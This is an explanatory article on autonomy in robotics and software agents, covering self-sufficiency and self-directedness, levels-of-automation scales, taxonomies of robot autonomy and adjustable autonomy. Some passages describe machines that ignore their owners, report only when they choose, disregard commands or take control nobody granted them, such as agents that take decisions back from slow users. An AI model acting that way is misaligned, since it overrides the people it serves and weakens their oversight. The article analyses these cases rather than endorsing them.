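# Kinds of autonomy in robotics and agent design: adjustable, sliding, shared, user and other qualified senses

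## What autonomy means, and why researchers add a qualifier

Autonomy, in robotics and in the design of software agents (programs that sense their surroundings and act on them to reach some goal), means acting under one's own control. The word joins the Greek *autos*, self, and *nomos*, law. For most of its history it was mainly a term in law and philosophy for the right of a person or a nation to run its own affairs. Engineers borrowed it in the second half of the twentieth century, when people were arguing about which work should go to machines. Müller, Müller and colleagues (2021) observe in *Industrial autonomous systems*, a survey of about 200 publications, that the word came to mean a property rather than a right. Engineers ask what a factory robot would have to be able to do to operate without interference.

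The older meaning survived, so the word now covers both what a machine can do and what people let it do. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues distinguish these two senses in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. Self-sufficiency is being able to do a task without help. French speakers mean this when they call a person who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is being free from outside control in choosing what to do, as an autonomous region within a country is. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) call self-sufficiency the descriptive side of autonomy, which is roughly the ability engineers build into a machine, and self-directedness the prescriptive side, which is roughly the freedom people grant it.

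A machine can have either without the other. The early Mars rovers could do a fair amount on their own, but a mistake would have been so expensive that NASA kept a large team of engineers micromanaging them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. A household thermostat can work well for years with nobody watching. Outdoors in Antarctica, it would be just as free from interference but unable to do its job, because it wasn't designed for that cold. Bradshaw and colleagues call it over-trust when people leave a machine to itself in conditions beyond its abilities.

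How much freedom people grant a machine depends on more than its ability. The consequences of failure were a reason to restrict the rovers, but NASA designed its Remote Agent software to run with no human in the loop. The software was to direct uncrewed spacecraft on distant planetary missions, where signals from Earth would arrive too late to deal with an urgent problem. Johnson and colleagues find that the two senses of autonomy arose one after the other in the history of drones. Engineers first worked on getting the aircraft to fly stably and follow waypoints. The question then became what their operators (the people who direct or supervise a machine while it runs) were willing to let the aircraft do alone.

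Bradshaw and colleagues think even a machine with plenty of both creates a problem of its own, because the people working beside it can't tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish.

Bradshaw's group also uses household vacuum cleaners to illustrate the difference between self-sufficiency and self-directedness. A person has to push a manual cleaner over the carpet. A push-button cleaner covers the floor by itself, but a person has to start it and put it away. A self-starting cleaner decides when to clean and returns to recharge on its own. The push-button cleaner is self-sufficient in cleaning. The self-starting one is also self-sufficient in power, and it has some self-directedness because its owner no longer chooses when it cleans. If the owner locks it in a cupboard between Saturdays, it loses that self-directedness but keeps the same abilities.

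### Autonomous from whom, and about what

The push-button cleaner is independent of its owner about the route but dependent on its owner about the timing, so it can't simply be called autonomous or not. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is a relation, and he distinguished autonomy from the stimuli of the environment from autonomy from other agents. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) added that an agent is autonomous or dependent with respect to a particular resource it needs and a particular goal it pursues. Anything an agent needs between sensing and acting can be such a resource. Johnson and colleagues list the ones Castelfranchi considered, including information, know-how, planning, reasoning, monitoring and skill. An agent might depend on others for any of these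 and not for the rest.

The philosopher Vincent Müller (2012) defines autonomy more tightly in *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments*. The less an agent relies on another agent's input to pursue its goals, the more autonomous it is from that agent. One can narrow this to a type of input or ability, such as navigation. Müller requires both parties to be agents, so an animal that can live only in one particular cave is no less autonomous for it. Castelfranchi and Falcone disagree, since for them an agent can depend on its environment too.

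The disagreement affects how to interpret terms such as "energy autonomy", which engineers use for a robot's ability to run for long periods without a power outlet. Because an outlet is not an agent, the term makes sense under Müller's restriction only as shorthand for independence from the person who would otherwise plug the robot in. Castelfranchi and Falcone's version covers the engineers' usage without reinterpretation, which is a good reason to prefer it when the aim is to understand the terms researchers actually use.

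Calling something autonomous leaves open whom or what it is autonomous from, in which matters, and to what degree. Johnson and colleagues add that the answer holds only for a given task and situation, and give the example of a robot that can navigate autonomously, but only in an office. The same applies to people. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a Navy SEAL, whom most people would call highly autonomous, relies on teammates for work that no single person could do, and the team relies on the rest of the mission. A qualifier usually specifies one of the details that "autonomous" alone leaves the reader to guess.

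### Goals, plans and actions

Much of the later argument depends on whether a machine controls its goals, its plans or its actions. A goal is a state of affairs to reach or maintain, such as a clean floor by six o'clock. A plan is an ordered set of actions for reaching the goal, such as cleaning the hall, then the bedroom, then returning to the charger. An action is a single step, such as turning left at a table leg. A machine can control its actions without controlling its goal, as a robot vacuum cleaner normally does.

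Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, give the idea of a goal a mathematical form and get a measure of self-sufficiency out of it. Let *S* be the set of all states the environment can be in. The goal *G* is a subset of *S*. For a thermostat that controls an air conditioner, *G* contains every state in which the room is at or below the chosen temperature. Now let the robot *R* run from every possible starting state up to a time limit. The paths it traces through *S* make up its behaviour potential, *BP(R)*. The paths that pass through a goal state in time make up its success potential, *SP(R)*. The measure, which they call fulfilment, is the ratio of the two:

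$$\text{fulfilment} = \frac{|SP(R)|}{|BP(R)|}$$

A robot with a fulfilment of one always succeeds and never needs help. The thermostat has a fulfilment of one, given enough time and a strong enough air conditioner, but its behaviour potential is tiny. This partly explains why people can call a thermostat autonomous and still find the label slightly odd.

Goodrich and colleagues also computed the best policy (a rule assigning an action to each state) for a simulated robot crossing a walled grid from one corner to the opposite corner, with a reward for arriving and a penalty for bumping into walls. When only 40% of its moves went in the intended direction, the policy kept steering the robot back to a spot near where it began, because the narrow passages out carried too great a risk of collision. When 90% of moves went as intended, fulfilment was high, but they had also lengthened the time limit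 and given later rewards more weight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more reliable movement. Nobody interfered with the robot in either case, yet when its moves were unreliable it made little progress, even though it chose every action itself.

### Automatic and autonomous

*Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, the Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, describes an autonomous system as one that works without human control and takes on tasks too complex for programmers to specify in advance what it should do in each situation. The entry uses airbags and fire alarms to show why the first condition is not enough, since both work without human control but few people would call them autonomous.

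Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, contrast automatic and autonomous systems. An automatic system, such as their example of a driverless subway, has a fixed set of tasks, doesn't learn, can't choose new goals, and behaves predictably unless it breaks. An autonomous system learns and adapts, pursues fairly general goals, needs no constant supervision, and is harder to predict. Pianca and Santucci complain, with some justification, that even writers who define the two words carefully use them interchangeably afterward.

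There is no sharp line between automatic and autonomous machines. Goodrich and colleagues contrast a toaster that heats every kind of bread for the same time with one that senses how brown the toast is, and they associate only the sensing one with autonomy. Pianca and Santucci would still count the sensing toaster as automatic, because its designers programmed its response to the sensor. In both accounts, an automatic machine runs through responses fixed in advance, while an autonomous one works out at least some of its steps from what it finds. A self-starting vacuum cleaner is automatic if a timer starts it at ten, but it begins to count as autonomous if it works out when to start from the state of the floor and the household's habits.

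Official definitions differ on whether an autonomous machine must be able to choose its goal. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, reserves autonomy for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. ISO's vocabulary for ships (2022) requires only that automation can run a process without human assistance under certain conditions. The push-button cleaner is autonomous while it works under the ship definition, but even the self-starting one isn't autonomous under the general AI definition, because it can't decide to do something other than clean floors.

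Most engineers call a machine autonomous even if people set its goals. bidt quotes definitions from the German academy acatech and the US standards institute NIST in which people set the goal and the machine reaches it. Müller and colleagues allow an industrial system to vary its intermediate goals but not its final ones. In research on human-robot interaction, according to the review *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, the predominant meaning is the degree to which a robot runs without continuous supervision or intervention. The ISO/IEC standard defines an AI system as one that works toward objectives set by humans and an AI agent as an "automated" entity, so hardly anything it covers could count as autonomous under its own definition of autonomy.

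The philosopher Müller offers a way around the dispute by treating the choice of goals as a further degree of autonomy rather than a requirement for it. Müller argues that anything that sets its own goals still does so within the limits of its design and for the sake of some higher goal. This fits the relational account well, because a machine can be autonomous about its actions, its plans or its goals, and one has to say which.

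### Nineteen names

By the 2010s, researchers had many terms for specifying which kind of autonomy they meant. Vernon's (2013) summer-school lecture, *Navigating the Mazes of Autonomy and Embodiment in Cognitive Systems*, listed nineteen in alphabetical order, from adaptive autonomy to user autonomy, with the literature each came from. Sixteen of these terms can be roughly grouped under four questions.

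| Question | Names on Vernon's list | Asked of a vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| How do person and machine divide control? | adjustable, shared, sliding, subservient | Who steers, and who can take over? |
| From whom, or from whose rules, is the machine independent? | norm, social, user | Can it start without its owner's say? |
| What does the machine decide about? | behavioural, belief, mental, motivational | Does it judge for itself that a floor is dirty? |
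| Does the machine maintain itself? | adaptive, basic, biological, constitutive, energy | Does it find its own charger? |

The other three are different. Agent autonomy and robotic autonomy specify whose autonomy is under discussion, and causal autonomy measures how far a system, rather than its environment, brings about the link between the two. The list is also incomplete. It omits goal autonomy, which Castelfranchi and Falcone discuss by name, and Vernon and Vincze (2017) put the total at more than twenty in *Cognition-Autonomy Framework*, a report for a European robotics project.

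Vernon sorts kinds of autonomy into two families, robotic and biological. In the robotic family, he and Vincze distinguish the strength of autonomy, meaning how much unpredictability a machine can cope with, from its degree, meaning how much it operates without a human operator's help. They equate strength with self-sufficiency and degree with self-directedness, but the second match is inexact. An operator may step in because the robot is stuck or because the operator doesn't trust it. Both lower the degree of autonomy on their scale, though a robot that gets help when stuck has lost no freedom.

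These names come from different fields. Sliding and shared autonomy come from people who build robots that work with human operators, while user, social and norm autonomy come from research on societies of software agents. Constitutive and basic autonomy come from theoretical biology and artificial life, where researchers study how a living thing keeps itself in existence. The names therefore overlap, and authors distinguish them in different ways. Johnson and colleagues treat sliding autonomy and adaptive automation as the same idea as adjustable autonomy. Vernon and Vincze first group adjustable, shared, sliding and subservient autonomy as related terms for the balance between human and machine operation. To avoid confusion, they then keep "shared" for robots that actively cooperate with a person and "adjustable" for robots that a person helps. "Adaptive" is the most confusing term, because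 two authors who use it may be writing about unrelated subjects. In Johnson and colleagues' discussion, it describes a system that works out at runtime which functions to automate, whereas the sources that Vernon gives for adaptive autonomy belong to the biological tradition.

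## Autonomy as a position on a scale, and the case against a single scale

Many engineers describe a machine's autonomy with a number, its level on a scale from full human control to full machine control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, while studying remote underwater work. Most uncrewed undersea vehicles were then teleoperated, meaning that a person at a distance commanded every movement. Computers were becoming small and cheap enough to take over part of the work, but nobody could yet build a robot that would do all of it. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the levels were a reply to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

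### Ten levels and a second axis

The table paraphrases the ten levels listed in *Autonomy*, an online survey article on human-robot interaction. The right-hand column applies them to the decision of when a robot vacuum cleaner should start.

| Level | What the computer does | The vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The owner picks the time |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Lists every free hour this week |
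| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Lists three good times |
| 4 | Suggests one | Proposes six o'clock |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Cleans at six if the owner taps "yes" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | Cleans at six unless the owner objects by then |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Cleans, then sends a message |
| 8 | Acts, then reports if the person asks | Cleans, and answers if the owner asks |
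| 9 | Acts, then reports if it decides to | Cleans, and sends a message only when it judges one worthwhile |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Cleans when it decides to, whatever the owner wants |

The steps don't all change the same thing. From level 2 to level 4, the computer leaves the person fewer options to consider. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens if the owner doesn't respond. If the owner is asleep, a level 5 cleaner stays in its dock, but a level 6 cleaner starts. From level 7 to level 9, the cleaner starts regardless, and the owner becomes less likely to find out that it did.

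The 1978 wording was a little different. In Vernon's summary, the person at level 1 does everything except put the result into effect, which the computer does. So even the lowest level involved a computer that carried out instructions, and the scale was mainly about who decides. Goodrich and colleagues similarly observe that Sheridan's levels specify who is responsible for starting, stopping or interrupting the machine's behaviour, on the assumption that the machine can do the job.

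Sheridan and Verplank accounted for the difficulty of the job with a second axis, task entropy, which the widely cited list of levels leaves out. It runs from tasks that people can specify completely in advance to tasks that nobody can predict. Clockwork and what they called a perfect robot are both fully automatic, but clockwork does a prespecified task, while the perfect robot copes with an unpredictable one. At the manual end of the diagram, a person doing prespecified work is a "human slave", while unpredictable work is dignified. Supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer instructions from time to time and watches it carry them out, lies between these extremes.

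Vernon's distinction between the strength and the degree of autonomy comes from this diagram. Clockwork and the perfect robot both run without a person, so they would be at the same level, and only the second axis distinguishes them.

### Later scales

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single level of automation with a separate level for each of four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting). They offered the model as an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. A satellite navigation device, for example, is high on acquiring and analysing information because it finds the car's position and works out possible routes by itself. It is at roughly level 4 on deciding because it suggests a route, and at level 1 on acting because the driver does all the driving.

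By contrast, the engineering association SAE International grades only one function, driving, in its standard J3016. The standard's six levels are no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5).

In 2014, Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers published an autonomy scale for robots in general. They define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan, and act toward a task goal without external control. Goodrich and colleagues summarise the design method behind the scale as identifying the tasks, working out which parts the robot can and will perform, and then creating a means for a person to influence it. Other researchers have since written levels of autonomy for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to plan and take actions through software tools.

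Neglect tolerance measures autonomy by how long people can leave a robot alone. A robot that they can ignore for an hour is more autonomous than one that needs attention every minute. The measure is easy to apply to a mobile robot, but *Autonomy* notes that it fits less well where the interesting part is the kind of intelligence a conversation would reveal.

Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, turned a similar idea into mathematics. Let *u(t)* be the user's input to the system at time step *t*, and let ⟨⟩ stand for no input. They define four levels by the pattern of input over time:

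| Level | Pattern of input |
|---|---|
| A0, non-autonomous | *u(t)* ≠ ⟨⟩ at every step |
| A1, intermittent autonomous | Steps with input and steps without it both keep recurring |
| A2, eventually autonomous | After some time *t*, there is never any input again |
| A3, fully autonomous | *u(t)* = ⟨⟩ at every step |

Their example of A1 is a vacuum cleaner that runs until it gets stuck and needs a person to free it. If it learns from experience how to move on each type of floor, it may reach A2. Because A1 covers everything between constant and vanishing input, a machine that needs help every second minute falls in the same class as one that needs help every millionth minute, or about once in 1.9 years. Kugele and colleagues therefore add a ratio for the stretch of time up to *t*:

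$$\alpha = \frac{\text{number of steps without user input}}{t}$$

For these two machines α is 0.5 and 0.999999. Kugele and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio counts every message equally, although "clean the kitchen" settles much more than "turn left". The ratio also counts the input a machine gets, whereas their verbal definitions concern the input it needs. A nervous owner who keeps interrupting a capable cleaner lowers its α, and an owner who ignores a stuck cleaner raises it. Neglect tolerance avoids this second problem as long as "can leave alone" means that the robot keeps doing its job.

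### Does more machine control mean less human control?

People who describe a machine's autonomy with a single level usually assume three things: that more machine involvement means equally less human involvement, that one number can cover everything the machine does, and that a higher level is better. The first assumption is the most basic, because without it the two ends of the scale aren't opposites.

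Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, find that the scale of Beer, Fisk and Rogers and a similar one for unmanned vehicles both trade robot autonomy against human involvement. On either scale, a robot has 0% autonomy when its operator is 100% involved. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the Sheridan-Verplank list "mind-limiting" for the same reason. He puts human control and automation on separate axes and wants designers to aim for a high level of both. A phone camera, for example, focuses and sets the exposure far faster than a photographer could, but the photographer still chooses the picture and the moment and can override the settings.

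Highly automated industrial systems can also need human involvement. Bainbridge (1983) cites electric power networks, which need people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve them. This involvement falls short of Shneiderman's high human control, since someone can be very busy around a machine and have little say in what it does next.

A defender of the single scale could reasonably reply that the camera and the photographer are dividing up a task. The camera controls the exposure and the photographer controls the framing, so the old trade-off might still hold for each separate decision. Properly refuting the single scale would require a counterexample that involves only one decision.

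Kim and colleagues plot robots on two axes. The horizontal axis is operator disinvolvement, meaning how little the human operator does while the robot runs. The vertical axis is the robot's goal-directed involvement, meaning how far the robot itself works toward a goal that it represents internally. They don't require self-awareness or anything else mental beyond that representation. A teleoperated robot is low on both axes, because the operator does everything and the robot would sit idle without one. A robot vacuum cleaner is high on both. If the operator and the robot divided a fixed amount of involvement between them, every robot would lie on the line between these two robots.

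A drone swarm does not fall on that line. Kim and colleagues place it low on operator disinvolvement, like the teleoperated robot, but high on the robots' own involvement, because the operator and the drones are both heavily involved. The reply about the camera may apply here too. If the operator chooses where the swarm goes and each drone chooses how to avoid its neighbours, they are again making different decisions.

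The wandering robot is a harder case for the single scale. Nanavati and colleagues built a robot that explores its surroundings arbitrarily, with no destination. No operator steers it, so operator disinvolvement is complete. If the robot has no purpose for its wandering, it has no goal-directed involvement either. When it turns, for example, no person has chosen the direction, and the robot hasn't chosen it in pursuit of a goal. Human and machine involvement are then both zero, which can't happen on a one-for-one scale.

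The researchers let the robot wander so that they could run studies without building a navigation system. That purpose doesn't count on these scales, which describe control while a machine is running, because the researchers acted on it before switching the robot on. The example does depend on defining machine involvement by goals. Kugele and colleagues measure only user input, so on their measure the robot would be fully autonomous.

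### One number for many functions

Kugele and colleagues argue against rating the autonomy of whole machines. Suppose a car drives itself but lets the passengers choose the radio station. It is autonomous in driving but not in playing music, and modern cars have thousands of such functions. They conclude that a system can safely be called autonomous only if all its functions are, and not autonomous only if none are. For any system in between, one has to say which function one means.

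According to *Autonomy*, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman suggested that the older scales in effect represent an average over all of a machine's tasks, and that a scale is most useful when applied to each subtask separately. An average hides the information a designer most needs, namely which parts of the work the machine does. The navigation device analyses a lot but doesn't steer, while a cruise control works the accelerator but leaves the choice of speed to the driver. The two could easily have similar averages, though drivers would have to watch for quite different failures. Averaging is also doubtful arithmetic, because the ten levels are ranks, like places in a race, and the step from 4 to 5 may not be the same size as the step from 8 to 9.

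Even a scale for a single function can combine two quantities. When Kugele and colleagues translate the SAE levels into their own, high and full driving automation are both A3, because neither needs input from a driver. They differ in the range of conditions the car can handle. Conditional automation, such as a highway autopilot, is intermittent autonomy with an α close to one in a limited setting. So at a higher SAE level, sometimes the driver does less and sometimes the car can handle more conditions. These two quantities, which the SAE scale combines in one list, are close to Sheridan and Verplank's two axes.

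Kugele and colleagues state the operating context as well as the level of autonomy. A drone that flies by itself only in light winds and one that does so in any weather may both be fully autonomous, but the claim is much stronger for the second. A vacuum cleaner may be fully autonomous in a flat whose floors and furniture its designers anticipated, but only intermittently autonomous in another flat.

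### Is a higher level better?

Some researchers openly treat the top of the scale as the target. Kim and colleagues quote a paper that describes full autonomy as "an essential objective". Shneiderman thinks the levels encourage this, because a list that ends in full automation suggests that designers should aim for it.

But a higher level gives a machine more permission without making it more capable. A vacuum cleaner that misses the corners when its owner approves each run will still miss them at level 10, and it may not report this to the owner. Goodrich and colleagues propose levels based instead on measures of success such as fulfilment. A higher level would then mean that the robot had become more capable, but not necessarily that people should leave it alone.

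*Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes how people can have the authority to control a machine but be unable to intervene in time. In its hypothetical example, trading algorithms that execute transactions at high speed with no trader overseeing them could destabilise a market before anyone had time to react. The same problem can arise with any machine that acts faster than its supervisors can, even if it is good at its task.

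*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which builds on Shneiderman's two axes, calls low automation with high human control "over-control" and treats it as a risk alongside over-automation. Making NASA's distant spacecraft wait for an engineer on Earth to approve every action, for example, would be over-control. The best level of automation therefore depends on the task, the conditions and how serious mistakes would be, and it may change while the machine is running.

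*Autonomy* treats autonomy as worth having only so far as it supports useful interaction between people and robots. It also questions whether full autonomy is the hardest thing to build, since a robot that works with a person as a peer has to act with full autonomy at the right moments and also cooperate and perhaps handle social situations. The most advanced robot might therefore spend much of its time well below the top of the scale. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it, and that it can give them the new work of coordinating with the machine. Only experiments can show how well people do that work.

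### What scales are good for

A single number can be a useful label for a system's autonomy even if it is a poor theory of it. Traffic laws have to specify who must be ready to drive, and buyers want to know before setting off whether the car will need help. A short list of levels that everyone reads the same way meets both needs without a full analysis of every function. Officials were using such lists long before the current generation of self-driving cars. For example, the chapter *Automation* (2003) in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard for human factors includes a chart of levels from high to low.

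A label works only if people agree on what it applies to. Kugele and colleagues report that SAE proposes avoiding the phrase "autonomous vehicle" and referring instead to a vehicle equipped with a level 3, 4 or 5 automated driving system. The longer phrase is clumsy, but it makes clear that the level applies to driving and not to the vehicle's other functions, such as the radio.

Levels are also convenient in experiments. A researcher can have one group of people work with a robot that needs a lot of input and another with a robot that needs little, and compare the results. The levels don't have to be evenly spaced or capture everything autonomy means, as long as the researcher says exactly what differs between the groups.

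Critics also complained that the ten levels gave designers no guidance on how to use them. Sheridan replies that the original paper was never meant to give any. That is fair, since Sheridan and Verplank wanted to show that there were options between manual and automatic, and the list did that well. It is less help for choosing a level for a new machine, because it gives no reasons for picking one level over another.

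### Six forms of robot autonomy

One can measure how much the single scale still dominates by counting papers. Kim and colleagues searched four leading publications on human-robot interaction for articles with a word beginning "auton" in the title, abstract or keywords, up to July 2023. After excluding short formats such as extended abstracts, they had 500 papers. Of these, 238 used autonomy only as a label, as in "autonomous robot", without indicating what it meant. Another 235 defined it, 98 explicitly and 137 implicitly. Of the rest, 16 mentioned robot autonomy only when summarising earlier work and 11 were about human autonomy.

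Of the 235 papers with a definition, 178 (about 76%) defined autonomy by the absence of a human operator. Kim and colleagues make the sensible guess that the label-only papers use the term in the same sense, if in any particular sense. Four researchers agreed on the categories using 40 of the papers. Only one researcher then classified each of the other 460, unless the case was ambiguous, so the exact numbers for implied definitions depend somewhat on individual judgement. The gap between 178 and the next largest category is too wide for this to matter much.

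Kim and colleagues combined these findings with ideas about human autonomy from philosophy, psychology and other fields, and arrived at six forms. A paper could count toward more than one form, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 235.

| Form | What it measures | Papers | A vacuum cleaner has more of it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | How little the operator does while the robot runs | 178 | Nobody steers it |
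| Shared | How far operator and robot both pursue a goal while it runs | 49 | Its owner points out spills as it cleans |
| Cognitive | How much the robot reasons, decides and learns | 34 | It works out which rooms get dirty fastest |
| Non-deterministic | How much of its behaviour people leave open beforehand | 18 | It plans its own route |
| Physical | How much the robot acts physically | 4 | It roams the whole house and recharges itself |
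| Intentional | How far the robot works toward a goal it represents | 3 | It keeps track of what it still has to clean |

Shared autonomy combines operational and intentional autonomy, the two axes from the drone swarm example, and is highest when operator and robot are about equally involved. The table also shows that the two-axis picture is new, since only three papers in the review used anything like the vertical axis. Kim and colleagues are therefore proposing a way to talk about autonomy more than reporting an established one.

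A robot has more non-deterministic autonomy the less people settle before they switch it on. A robot told to go "forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre" has little of it, and a robot told to "get to the goal" has more. A robot can have intentional autonomy without much of this form, since it may persistently pursue a goal along a path that its programmers laid down in every detail. The name is a bit misleading, because route-planning software can be deterministic in the usual sense, always giving the same route for the same map. Kim and colleagues admit that they don't know how to measure this form. They consider counting the "if" statements in a robot's code or the kinds of environment it might meet, but in each case the program still determines what the robot does in a given situation.

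Cognitive autonomy includes ordinary decision-making, moral reasoning and the ability to disregard human commands. Only one paper in the review gave a robot that last ability, which is very different from running without an operator. An unsupervised vacuum cleaner may still stop whenever its owner presses a button, and a robot under constant supervision could refuse an order.

Kim and colleagues use this difference to explain contradictory findings on trust. One study they cite found that people trusted a robot more when it was more autonomous, and another found that they trusted it less. Kim and colleagues suggest that both may be right. The first study seems to have measured how much a person intervened, while the second seems to have measured the robot's cognitive abilities. People might be glad that a robot doesn't need constant help but still be uneasy if it seems to think for itself.

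This explanation is plausible, but nobody in the review tested it. The negative result comes from a field study by Babel, Kraus and Baumann of how people reacted to a robot in a public place. People who encounter a robot unexpectedly may distrust it for reasons unrelated to its cognitive abilities. To test the explanation, researchers would have to vary how often an operator steps in and, separately, how much the robot appears to reason, all in the same setting, and see whether trust rises with one and falls with the other.

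## Adjustable autonomy: changing who decides

Adjustable autonomy lets the person, the machine or both change the level of automation without stopping the machine, since the best level may change while it is running. NASA researchers worked on the idea in the 1990s with a crewed mission to Mars in mind. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) defines it as an autonomous system's ability to move between many levels of autonomy while it operates. At the time, designers usually fixed the level in advance. Many systems let the user choose only between manual and autonomous operation.

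A Mars rover would have needed something between full human control and full autonomy. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to reach Earth and return, which is too slow for anyone there to teleoperate a rover for long. An astronaut on Mars could do it, but steering a rover across miles of dull, safe ground would waste time the crew didn't have. And no rover of the time could have spent ten days finding interesting images and soil samples on its own and then returned safely. Dorais and colleagues wanted the rover to drive itself over easy ground and an astronaut to take over at a dangerous slope or an interesting rock. The astronaut might take over only the camera while the rover carried on with its mission. Even under manual control, software would keep the astronaut from accidentally draining the battery or tipping the rover over.

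They also argued on economic grounds that much of the work in building a fully autonomous rover goes into situations it will probably never meet, and that it is simpler to build one that can call a person for help. They wanted people to be able to step in as much as they liked but to have to do so as little as possible.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) uses the term more narrowly, to mean that an agent adjusts its own autonomy by transferring control of a decision to someone else, usually its user, in key situations. The agent can hand over one decision and keep the others, so this definition doesn't require a single level of autonomy for the whole machine. Under either definition, a designer must decide who may make the change, what changes, and when.

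### Who may make the change

Dorais and colleagues let the user, another system or the autonomous system itself change the level of autonomy. Other researchers name these cases separately. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review of 181 documents, Bernabei and Costantino (2024) call automation adaptable if the human operator has the authority to change who does what, adaptive if the machine has it, and hybrid if the authority can move between them. A vacuum cleaner is adaptable if its owner can switch it to manual steering, and adaptive if it switches to manual by itself when it can't navigate.

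After drawing this distinction, Bernabei and Costantino call all three kinds "adaptive automation" because that is the most common label in the literature. Mark Scerbo, one of the pioneers they discuss, also used the term for systems in which either the user or the system can start a change. Johnson and colleagues therefore have precedent for using "adaptive automation" and "adjustable autonomy" for the same idea. It is still clearer to keep "adaptive" for changes the machine makes and "adjustable" for the whole family.

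| Term | Who can change the division of control | Who uses it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable autonomy | The user, another system or the machine | Dorais and colleagues |
| Adjustable autonomy | Mainly the agent, which hands decisions over and may take them back | Scerri and colleagues |
| Adaptable automation | The operator | Bernabei and Costantino |
| Adaptive automation | The machine | Bernabei and Costantino, in their definitions |
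| Adaptive automation | Either | Scerbo, and Bernabei and Costantino in the rest of their review |

Mixed initiative, a closely related idea, means that either party may start, take over or hand back parts of a joint task. The article *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* introduces it through a debate between people who wanted software agents to take care of users' needs automatically and people who wanted users to stay in control through graphical interfaces. Mixed initiative was a way to have some of both. On the Mars base that Dorais and colleagues imagine, for example, the crew enters new objectives and preferences, and the planning software revises the day's schedule around them.

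Scerri and colleagues distinguish adjustable autonomy from mixed-initiative decision-making by the assumptions behind each. Researchers on mixed-initiative decision-making assume that the user is always available, and often that there is little time pressure. An agent that needs an answer from someone who is driving to work can't assume either, so researchers on adjustable autonomy have to plan for a person who doesn't reply. The boundary isn't firm, and *Mixed-initiative Dynamic Autonomy (MIDA-VIC)* (2025) applies both ideas to rover missions, where the work ranges from controlling motors to supervising partly autonomous processes. Several operators with specialised roles share this work, so a designer also has to decide which of them may take control of what.

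Experiments haven't settled who should have the authority to change the level of automation. In those that Bernabei and Costantino report, operators had less workload, fatigue and anxiety and more confidence with adaptable automation than with adaptive automation. In others, hybrid automation beat both, improving human performance and reducing mental and physical workload. Bernabei and Costantino rate the replicability of these experiments in industry as low. They also find considerable scepticism about using adaptable automation for complex, critical work. One likely reason is that operators have the least time to hand tasks to the machine when they are overloaded and most need to do so.

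It also matters whether the system gives up control or takes it. A vacuum cleaner that stops to ask for help when it is unsure gives up some control, and the worst it is likely to do is annoy its owner. If it could decide that it no longer needed its owner's approval, it would be taking control that nobody had given it. Both changes are adaptive by the definition above. Adjustable autonomy can include the second kind. Dorais and colleagues include a rover that overrides a harmful command, and the agents that Scerri and colleagues built take decisions back from users who are slow to answer.

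### What can change

Dorais and colleagues list four things that a "level of autonomy" can refer to:

- how complex the commands are ("find evidence of stratification in a rock" needs more autonomy than "go straight 10 meters")
- how many subsystems the machine controls, such as its wheels alone or its scientific instruments as well
- when it will override manual control
- how long it operates autonomously, such as a day or a year

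These four can vary separately. A rover might run for a year on very simple commands, or carry out a complex one in an afternoon under close supervision. An instruction to raise the rover's level of autonomy is therefore ambiguous until someone says which of the four should change.

Bradshaw and colleagues, who distinguished self-sufficiency from self-directedness, give a more general answer. They use overlapping sets of actions to describe adjustments to a machine's permissions, obligations, possibilities and capabilities. The possible actions are everything that somebody could do in the current situation. The performable actions are the possible ones that a particular machine has the ability and resources to carry out, alone or with others. The permitted actions are those that people allow the machine to take, and some of these are also obligatory.

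Mopping the kitchen is possible, because a person with a mop could do it, but an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner can't perform it. Vacuuming the bedroom at three in the morning is performable, but the owner may not permit it. The owner may permit the cleaner to do the stairs, but most such machines can't climb them. What the cleaner can properly do by itself lies in the overlap:

$$\text{available actions} = \text{performable} \cap \text{permitted}$$

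Each kind of adjustment changes this picture in a different way.

| What changes | A rule for the vacuum cleaner | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | It may clean the bedroom only between nine and five | Night-time cleaning is no longer permitted |
| Obligation | It must return to its charger when the battery falls to 15% | One permitted action becomes compulsory |
| Possibility | Its owner leaves the study door open on Fridays | Cleaning the study becomes possible |
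| Capability | Its owner fits a mopping attachment on Saturdays | Mopping becomes performable |

The first two rules change the cleaner's self-directedness, and the other two change what it can do without help. Adding permissions increases a machine's freedom, while adding obligations reduces it. An obligation can also be a mistake if the machine can't perform the action, as when an owner orders a cleaner that can't clean stairs to do them every morning.

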